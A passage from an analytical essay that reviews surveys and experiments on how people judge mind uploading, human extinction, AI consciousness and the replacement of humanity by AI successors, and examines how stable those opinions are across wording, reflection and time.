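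Laakasuo and colleagues also conclude that people do not see uploading as dying. They found that people who were more anxious about death approved of uploading more, as if it offered a way to escape death. People who condemned suicide also approved of uploading more, which would be odd if they thought the scientist had killed himself.

The second reason seems to rest on a mistake. The questions about suicide were statements in its favour, such as "People should have the right to take their own lives", and according to the article a high score meant greater approval. People with high scores approved more of uploading. Unless the researchers reversed the scale before their analysis, people who accepted suicide were therefore more favourable to uploading, as one would expect if some participants thought the scientist had died and respected his choice. The link with anxiety about death is also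 weak, since it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for sexual disgust.

In a later study, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) gave a similar story to 1,007 Prolific users, who rated their approval of the scientist's decision from 1 to 7. People who believed that nothing survives death averaged 4.58, those who were uncertain 4.21, and those who believed in some kind of afterlife 3.91. The whole sample's average works out at about 4.2, just above the midpoint. About two thirds were atheists or agnostics, so a more religious public would probably approve less.

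People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also tended to approve less, but the correlation was only −0.19, which could account for about 4% of the variation in approval. The researchers had not planned these analyses.

None of this shows whether people think the uploaded mind is still the scientist. The questions were about whether he had acted morally, and a participant could defend his right to take the risk while believing that the upload killed him. Also, participants who read that he "wakes up" have more or less been told that he survived. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) distinguishes whether the person's identity is preserved from whether the person survives, and a better experiment could test beliefs about each separately. Either is at least conceivable without the other.

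Ladak and Caviola's experiments come closer to testing continuity. Ratings of their imaginary AI's consciousness rose most when it developed gradually from a human being and kept the person's memories and other psychological traits. They rose less when it was an exact digital copy of a human brain. So people may care about where a mind came from as well as how it works.

Philosophers use the same idea to argue that if engineers could replace a conscious brain bit by bit with digital parts, without consciousness disappearing at any point, then a fully digital mind could be conscious. *Futures with Digital Minds* lists this among the reasons to think such minds are possible. According to the 2015 paper, it is a mistake to prefer gradual replacement to scanning and copying the brain, because both end with the same digital mind. If that is right, the participants who were more generous to the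 gradual version were responding to the pace of replacement in the story, which should not matter.

No experiment seems to have tested how people judge a whole population that changes gradually. This could happen in at least two ways. Every person might be uploaded in turn and keep their memories, or people might have fewer and fewer children while the number of AI systems grows. Both could take equally long, but the second would leave nobody who remembers having been human.

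### What carries over to wholly artificial successors?

Most successionists have newly built AI systems in mind, and evidence about uploads applies to them only in part.

| | The uploaded scientist | A newly built AI successor |
|---|---|---|
| Was once a human being | Yes | No |
| Has a human's memories and personality | Yes | No, though it may have learned from human writing |
| Benefits a human who would otherwise die | Yes, if he survives the transfer | No |
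| Exists in a world where other humans live on | Yes | No, if replacement is complete |

The finding most likely to apply to AI successors is that approval of uploading depended little on where the mind was transferred. If people object no more to a human mind in a computer than to one in a chimpanzee, a dislike of silicon is probably not their main concern. In all four studies, people familiar with science fiction approved more of uploading, and they may well be more open to artificial successors.

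Other findings are unlikely to apply to AI successors. People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who placed a high value on purity, were more likely to condemn the scientist. They may have been reacting to what he did to his own body, and a society of robots would not involve altering human bodies. Anxiety about death may make a person welcome uploading as a way to live longer, but a newly built successor would not extend that person's life.

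Participants rated an AI higher when it had once been human, which suggests that people would find newly built successors harder to accept than uploaded humans. The researcher who told Samuel that the human spirit would live on in AI was in effect claiming that training on human text provides enough continuity. But participants on average rated Emma below an ant, even though it had human psychology, a human manner and the unanimous support of experts.

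### Three imagined respondents

A person's answer to Parfit's question does not reveal what they think of replacement. To see why, suppose that Anna, Ben and Clara each judge three outcomes against a world with no catastrophe:

- *Near-extinction* kills 6.4 billion people, and the survivors are certain to recover.
- *Extinction* kills all 8 billion.
- In *peaceful replacement*, people freely have fewer children until none are left, nobody dies early, and conscious, happy AI systems carry on.

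Anna counts only deaths. Ben counts deaths but also values humanity's continuation for its own sake, and would consider its end as bad as 3 billion deaths even if nobody were killed. In his view, successors would not make up for any of that loss. Clara counts deaths and all future experience, whoever has it. She considers the loss of humanity's future as bad as 100 billion deaths, and the successors' future good enough to offset 200 billion deaths. These figures are invented, and real estimates of the future's value could be far larger.

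| Badness, in billions of deaths | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-extinction | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Extinction | 8 | 11 | 108 |
| Second difference (extinction minus near-extinction) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 101.6 |
| Finds extinction uniquely bad? | No | No | Yes |
| Peaceful replacement | 0 | 3 | −100 (a gain) |
| Accepts peaceful replacement? | Yes | No | Yes |

Ben's case shows that people who don't find extinction uniquely bad need not accept replacement. Like most lay participants, he judges the first difference greater, because 6.4 is more than 4.6. Yet he thinks peaceful replacement would be as bad as 3 billion deaths. Anyone who puts the value of humanity's continuation above zero and below 4.8 billion deaths, and assigns no value to the successors, will give the same two answers.

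Clara shows that the reverse inference also fails. She finds extinction uniquely bad by a huge margin, for much the same reason as Parfit, but she would still welcome replacement because she expects it to produce more of what she values. A campaign that persuaded the public to care about the total amount of future experience could therefore make people both more afraid of extinction and more willing to be replaced.

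Clara's acceptance of replacement depends on the successors being conscious. If she thought there was only a 40% chance of that, the expected value of their future to her would be 80 billion, less than the 100 billion that humanity would lose, and she would reject replacement. People who rate Emma below an ant may share all of Clara's values and reject replacement only because they doubt that the successors would be conscious.

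Anna accepts replacement but is hardly a successionist, because the successors' happiness plays no part in her answer. She would be just as content if humanity died out peacefully and left an empty planet. If AI systems killed everyone to take over, she would object to the 8 billion deaths. Clara would object only if she also believed in a right not to be killed, since the deaths would reduce the gain she counts only from 100 billion to 92 billion.

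Ben might change his mind if the successors were uploaded people and he came to believe that humanity lived on in them, because he would then have lost nothing he values.

Anna and Ben would both belong to the majority in the experiments by Schubert and colleagues, and nobody knows how many people in that majority resemble Anna and how many resemble Ben. Americans on average consider even a painless extinction bad, but this finding does not distinguish the two, because everyone still dies and Anna would call that bad too. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask about humanity ending without anyone being killed.

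## How stable are these attitudes?

People's judgments of how bad extinction would be change easily when researchers draw their attention to the future, and Schubert and colleagues concluded that these views may be relatively unstable. The priority people give to preventing extinction has withstood two attempts at persuasion, but it varies a good deal with how and when researchers ask. An attitude that is stable over time may still change in response to argument, because someone who has given pollsters the same answer for twenty years may never have heard a good argument against it.

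| Kind of stability | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Across wordings | Randomly assigned groups give similar answers when researchers state the same facts in different words or in a different order |
| Under reflection | People told to think hard answer like people told to answer quickly |
| Against argument | People who have heard the best case for each side answer like people who have heard neither |
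| Over time | The same people give the same answers months later |

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how a question is worded. It suggests that an opinion is unstable only if the facts in the question stay the same. For example, someone who would hold a picnic in sunshine but cancel it in rain has a stable view of picnics, because their answer changes only with the weather.

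### What does a survey answer measure?

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes interviews in which Americans answered the same political questions in January and June 1980. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that such results arise because many people have no real opinion on an issue but politely pick an answer anyway, almost at random. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. If everyone either has a fixed opinion or guesses, and *s* is the share with an opinion, then *s* + 0.3(1 − *s*) = 0.5, and only about 29% of the people interviewed in 1980 would have had an opinion.

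Other scholars think most people have steady opinions that vague questions measure badly. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018) discuss this dispute in *Decomposing Public Opinion*, asking whether people's answers change because of weak attitudes or measurement error.

Zaller and Feldman reject both explanations and argue that most people have reasons, which they call considerations, for favouring each side of an issue. When an interviewer asks a question, people answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind. Chance partly determines which ones come to mind, but people are more likely to think of those they have thought about recently, including any the survey has just mentioned.

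One teacher in the study wanted more government spending in May 1987 because schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Both answers seem sincere. The researchers also asked some participants to say what a question's main phrases brought to mind before they answered it. On each of three issues, about 75% of these people showed some sign of conflicting views.

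A Cold War experiment also suggests that people do more than guess. When asked whether the United States should admit communist reporters, 37% of Americans agreed. The share was 73% in another group who were first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, presumably because that question made them think about fairness.

Zaller (2012) still considered the theory sound twenty years later, but thought it gave too little weight to firm opinions that people can't put into words. For example, someone may be strongly attached to humanity's survival without being able to say why or to express that attachment by comparing two differences.

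### What should happen when a question is new to people?

Few lay people can have thought about Parfit's comparison before a researcher put it to them. If those without an opinion guess, about half of them should choose the second difference (between near-extinction and extinction), whichever version they read. In the British control group, 23% chose it, so at most 47% can have been guessing. For the Americans, the limit is 38%.

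Guessing also can't explain why the utopian version raised the British share by 53 percentage points, since people who guess would split evenly in both versions. At least 53% of the British participants must have been responding to what they read, so Converse's explanation may be right about some participants but not most.

Zaller and Feldman's theory fits the results better. Someone who has never considered the question answers from whatever the text brings to mind. The plain version mentions two death tolls and nothing about the future, so most people choose the first difference. The reminder about long-term consequences adds another consideration, and more people choose the second. Added text should matter less to people who have already thought hard about the subject, and it made little difference to those devoted to reducing existential risk.

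The theory also implies that repeating a survey could make attitudes look more stable than they are. If a question always brings the same thing to mind, people may give the same answer every year without having a settled view. To test for stability, researchers would have to vary the wording as well as repeat the survey over time.

Another implication is that reflection can make a person's answer steadier without moving it towards Parfit's, because more thought pushes her towards the side on which she already has more reasons. Suppose that 30% of the reasons she could think of favour the second difference, and that all her reasons are equally strong. If she answers from the first reason that comes to mind, she will choose the second difference 30% of the time and has a 58% chance of giving the same answer on two occasions. If she thinks of five reasons and goes with the majority, she will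 choose the second difference only 16% of the time, and the chance of a repeated answer rises to 73%.

### Why do a few sentences work when arguments don't?

The utopian version more than tripled the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. But neither the question about a doomed city nor the lesson in expected value noticeably changed people's priorities.

We can compare these results by expressing them all in standard deviations. For the scales, we divide the difference between two averages by the typical spread of answers. For the shares, the usual method is to divide the difference in log odds by 1.81.

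| What differed | What participants judged | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian version, Britain | Which difference is greater | 1.31 |
| Utopian version, US | Which difference is greater | 1.20 |
| Reminder, Britain | Which difference is greater | 0.66 |
| Reminder, US | Which difference is greater | 0.57 |
| City question | How likely extinction must be to become the top priority | 0.22 |
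| City question | Priority of preventing extinction | 0.07 |
| Lesson in expected value | Likelihood of extinction | 0.37 |
| Lesson in expected value | Priority of preventing extinction | 0.01 |
| January and March control groups | Priority of preventing extinction | 0.85 |

One possible explanation is that most people have thought about hospitals and schools for years, so they have many considerations to draw on. A new consideration makes up half of the average for someone who had one before, but an eleventh for someone who had ten.

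The last row of the table is a problem for this explanation. The gap between the two control groups is larger than the effect of the reminder, so answers about familiar priorities can vary a lot too, although this comparison was not an experiment.

People's answers to unfamiliar questions aren't always easy to change. Probably few people had thought about whether an artificial colleague like Emma has feelings, but adding details to her story hardly raised participants' low ratings. Participants seem to have been much more willing to accept a utopia for the sake of argument than a machine that feels.

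A better explanation for much of the contrast is that the utopian version changes the facts. Someone with firm values could choose the first difference in the plain version and the second in the utopian one, so the tripling is poor evidence of instability. The reminder is a fairer test, because it mostly points out what participants could have worked out already. Its effect was about half as large as the utopian version's, but still far larger than the effect of either attempt to change people's priorities.

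The rest of the gap may be due to what each text drew attention to. The reminder pointed directly to the lost future, whereas someone could apply the lesson correctly while counting only the 8 billion people alive today. Coleman and colleagues also suggest that participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, or may have been reasoning roughly that way already. In either case, their priorities would stay the same even if they were open to persuasion.

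People's priorities also depend on whether they think prevention would achieve much. Coleman and colleagues mention that some people think extinction is inevitable and may therefore see little point in postponing it. Researchers could test whether priorities are harder to change by showing some people the reminder before they rank the issues and giving others the lesson before they answer Parfit's question.

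We can't learn much from either experiment about whether these attitudes would hold up against argument, because neither gave participants the case for both sides. Participants who chose the second difference after the reminder might have changed their minds again if they had read Narveson's case for being neutral about making happy people.

### Does careful thought lead people to Parfit's view?

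People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which asks questions that have an intuitive but wrong answer, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues take this as a possible sign that deliberation leads people to this view.

The link is too weak to suggest that most reflective people agree with Parfit. If each correct answer on the original three-question test multiplies the odds of choosing the second difference by 1.16 in Britain and 1.2 in the United States, people with three correct answers would choose it 32% and 29% of the time, respectively. This assumes that people with no correct answers choose it as often as the control groups did. The reported P value of 0.01 also supports the lower British ratio, since the printed 1.6 would have produced a far smaller P value with 1,050 people answering.

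Even a strong correlation would not show that deliberation causes the judgement. The test measures an existing trait, and people who score well may differ from others in many ways. For example, they may be less likely to misread Parfit's question as asking at which step more people die. Their scores would then predict their answers because they understood the question, not because they had thought longer about its moral side.

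The researchers also calculated the correlation across all five versions, which is a problem because careful readers probably take in more of the reminder and the description of utopia. Those texts would then lead them to choose the second difference more often, which could produce a correlation even if reflective people answered the plain version just like everyone else.

An experiment would have to assign people at random to think hard or answer quickly, as Caviola and colleagues did in their work on population ethics. Thinking hard moved participants' answers about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale from a smaller, happier civilisation towards a larger one, though on average they still preferred the smaller one. This gives some support to Schubert and colleagues' suggestion, because people who care about total happiness have more reason to mourn a lost future. But the participants were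 comparing civilisations and did not have to judge an extinction.

Zaller and Feldman's method would suit Parfit's question well. Before answering, participants could say what comes to mind when they think of 80% of people dying, and then of everyone dying, without the researcher mentioning the future. If as many people then chose the second difference as after the reminder, their own thoughts would be enough to lead them to that answer. If few did, the reminder probably works because people are told what to consider.

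A deliberative study would go further by having ordinary people spend hours or days hearing evidence and arguing with one another. Because participants would both reflect and argue, researchers would need to record what they heard and said to tell which had changed their minds. The focus groups planned for the ORI project may be a small step in this direction.

### How much does wording change answers about AI?

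In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults questions similar to those in other recent polls. It recruited them through Prolific and adjusted the results to reflect the population.

| View | Rethink Priorities | Earlier poll |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a pause on some AI research | 51% | 58–61% (YouGov) |
| Wants a federal agency to regulate AI, as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines | 70% | 55% (Monmouth University) |
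| Expects AI to do more good than harm | 48% | 9% (Monmouth University) |

Support for a pause was fairly stable across wordings. Rethink Priorities mentioned in its question that some technology leaders opposed the pause, which may explain why it found slightly lower support, but supporters still outnumbered opponents two to one.

The answers on good and harm were not stable, with a gap of 39 points between the Monmouth and Rethink Priorities polls. The polls were only a few months apart, so a real change in opinion seems unlikely to account for most of the gap. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile, and Rethink Priorities offered more answers between good and harm.

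These results suggest that people may have firmer views on what to do about AI than on whether it is good or bad overall. A pollster who asked about AI successors would probably face the same difficulty as Monmouth, since any description of the successors would affect what people imagine.

The polls also differ on extinction, partly because they asked about different time periods. YouGov set no deadline, and 44% of respondents said it was at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities found that 22% thought this at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within 10 years. Extinction is more likely over a longer period, so we would expect people with a settled view to give higher figures for longer periods.

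Worry is harder to measure. In the YouGov poll, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. But when Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, only 28% chose "a fair amount" or more. Many people probably become concerned about extinction when a pollster brings it up, then stop thinking about it. Rethink Priorities warned that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions" and began interviewing people in more depth.

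Exact percentages deserve particular caution. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* notes that people who answer in probabilities may not fully understand what the numbers imply. One way to identify weak opinions is to ask people how sure they are. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* did this because its author suspected that uncertainty explained why estimates of extinction differed so much between surveys. The post also compared "go extinct" with "wiped out".

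### Does it matter if writers describe AI as though it were human?

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* reports an experiment on how people's views of AI change after they read about it. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited 900 Americans through Prolific and kept the 815 who passed a reading test.

Most participants read seven or eight pages about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest films or products). Each text came in two versions, one of which used anthropomorphic language, describing AI as if it had human traits. For example, that version said nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other said nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether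 humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety tests work, and whether it is good for society.

The choice of language made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for language models and recommendation systems, they found evidence of no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 measures and an unclear result on the other. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven measures and was unclear on five. There was weak evidence of an effect on the remaining measure, which was about whether AI will be as good as human teachers. For recommendation systems alone, the evidence favoured no effect on ten measures and was unclear on three.

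These null results are more informative than a failure to find a difference, because the researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses and so can support the absence of an effect. But they measured only the immediate effect of one reading. Years of hearing that chatbots "think" and "want" things could still change people's views.

Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society than they had before, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if their views had changed than if they had not (this ratio is called the Bayes factor). They also had less confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. It was unclear whether they had become more worried about humans losing control of AI.

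The researchers compared these readers' answers before and after reading, but did not compare the change with that in the other groups. This matters for the result on safety testing, because the questions before and after were different and always came in the same order. The questions themselves could have caused some of the drop in confidence. The result on society is more convincing because the question was the same both times, although some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

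The contrast fits Zaller and Feldman's theory. An article about catastrophes gives readers several new reasons to like or fear AI, while saying that a model "exhibits patterns" instead of "behaves" gives them none. The theory may also apply to extinction, where the reminder about the future gave people a new reason to consider.

### Do people keep the same opinion over time?

Lay views of extinction looked much the same in the American samples that Coleman and colleagues surveyed in 2022 and 2024. But the samples were so small that the share who called extinction bad could differ by about nine points by chance, so the surveys could have missed a moderate change in public opinion.

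The samples also contained different people, and matching totals are weak evidence that individuals kept the same views. Suppose nobody had a settled view in 2022 and everyone answered at random, with a 69% chance of saying "bad", 25% of saying "neither" and 6% of saying "good". A second survey of the same people would give almost the same totals, even though about 46% would have changed their answer.

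To measure stability, researchers would need to ask the same people again, which neither Schubert and colleagues nor Coleman and colleagues report doing. If Parfit's question were repeated, some people would give the same answer twice by chance. If every British participant in the control group had a 23% chance of choosing the second difference each time, 64% would still repeat their answer, so only a rate well above that would be evidence of settled opinions.

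The AIMS survey has tracked American attitudes to AI since 2021, but the apparent rise in support for banning sentient AI may not be real. Even if the rise is real, people could have changed their minds about building sentient AI now without changing their views on AI replacing humanity.

### What about replacement?

Nobody knows yet whether opinions on AI replacing humanity are stable, because no one seems to have asked a representative sample about it directly even once. Participants in the experiment on anthropomorphic language were asked only whether AI would replace human workers and human interaction.

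If most people have no view on AI successors, their answers should depend heavily on how the question describes them. The phrase "worthy descendants" may remind people of their own children, while "machines replacing humanity" may remind them of films about killer robots. Opinions could therefore look favourable in one poll and hostile in another even if nobody had changed their mind.

But some attitudes toward replacement may be hard to change. Many people believe that a machine can never have feelings, and some may care about humanity's survival more deeply than they can explain. These people would probably give much the same answer however favorably a pollster described the successors. The evidence from Emma suggests that this group could be large, although participants were judging whether she had feelings, not whether AI should replace humanity.
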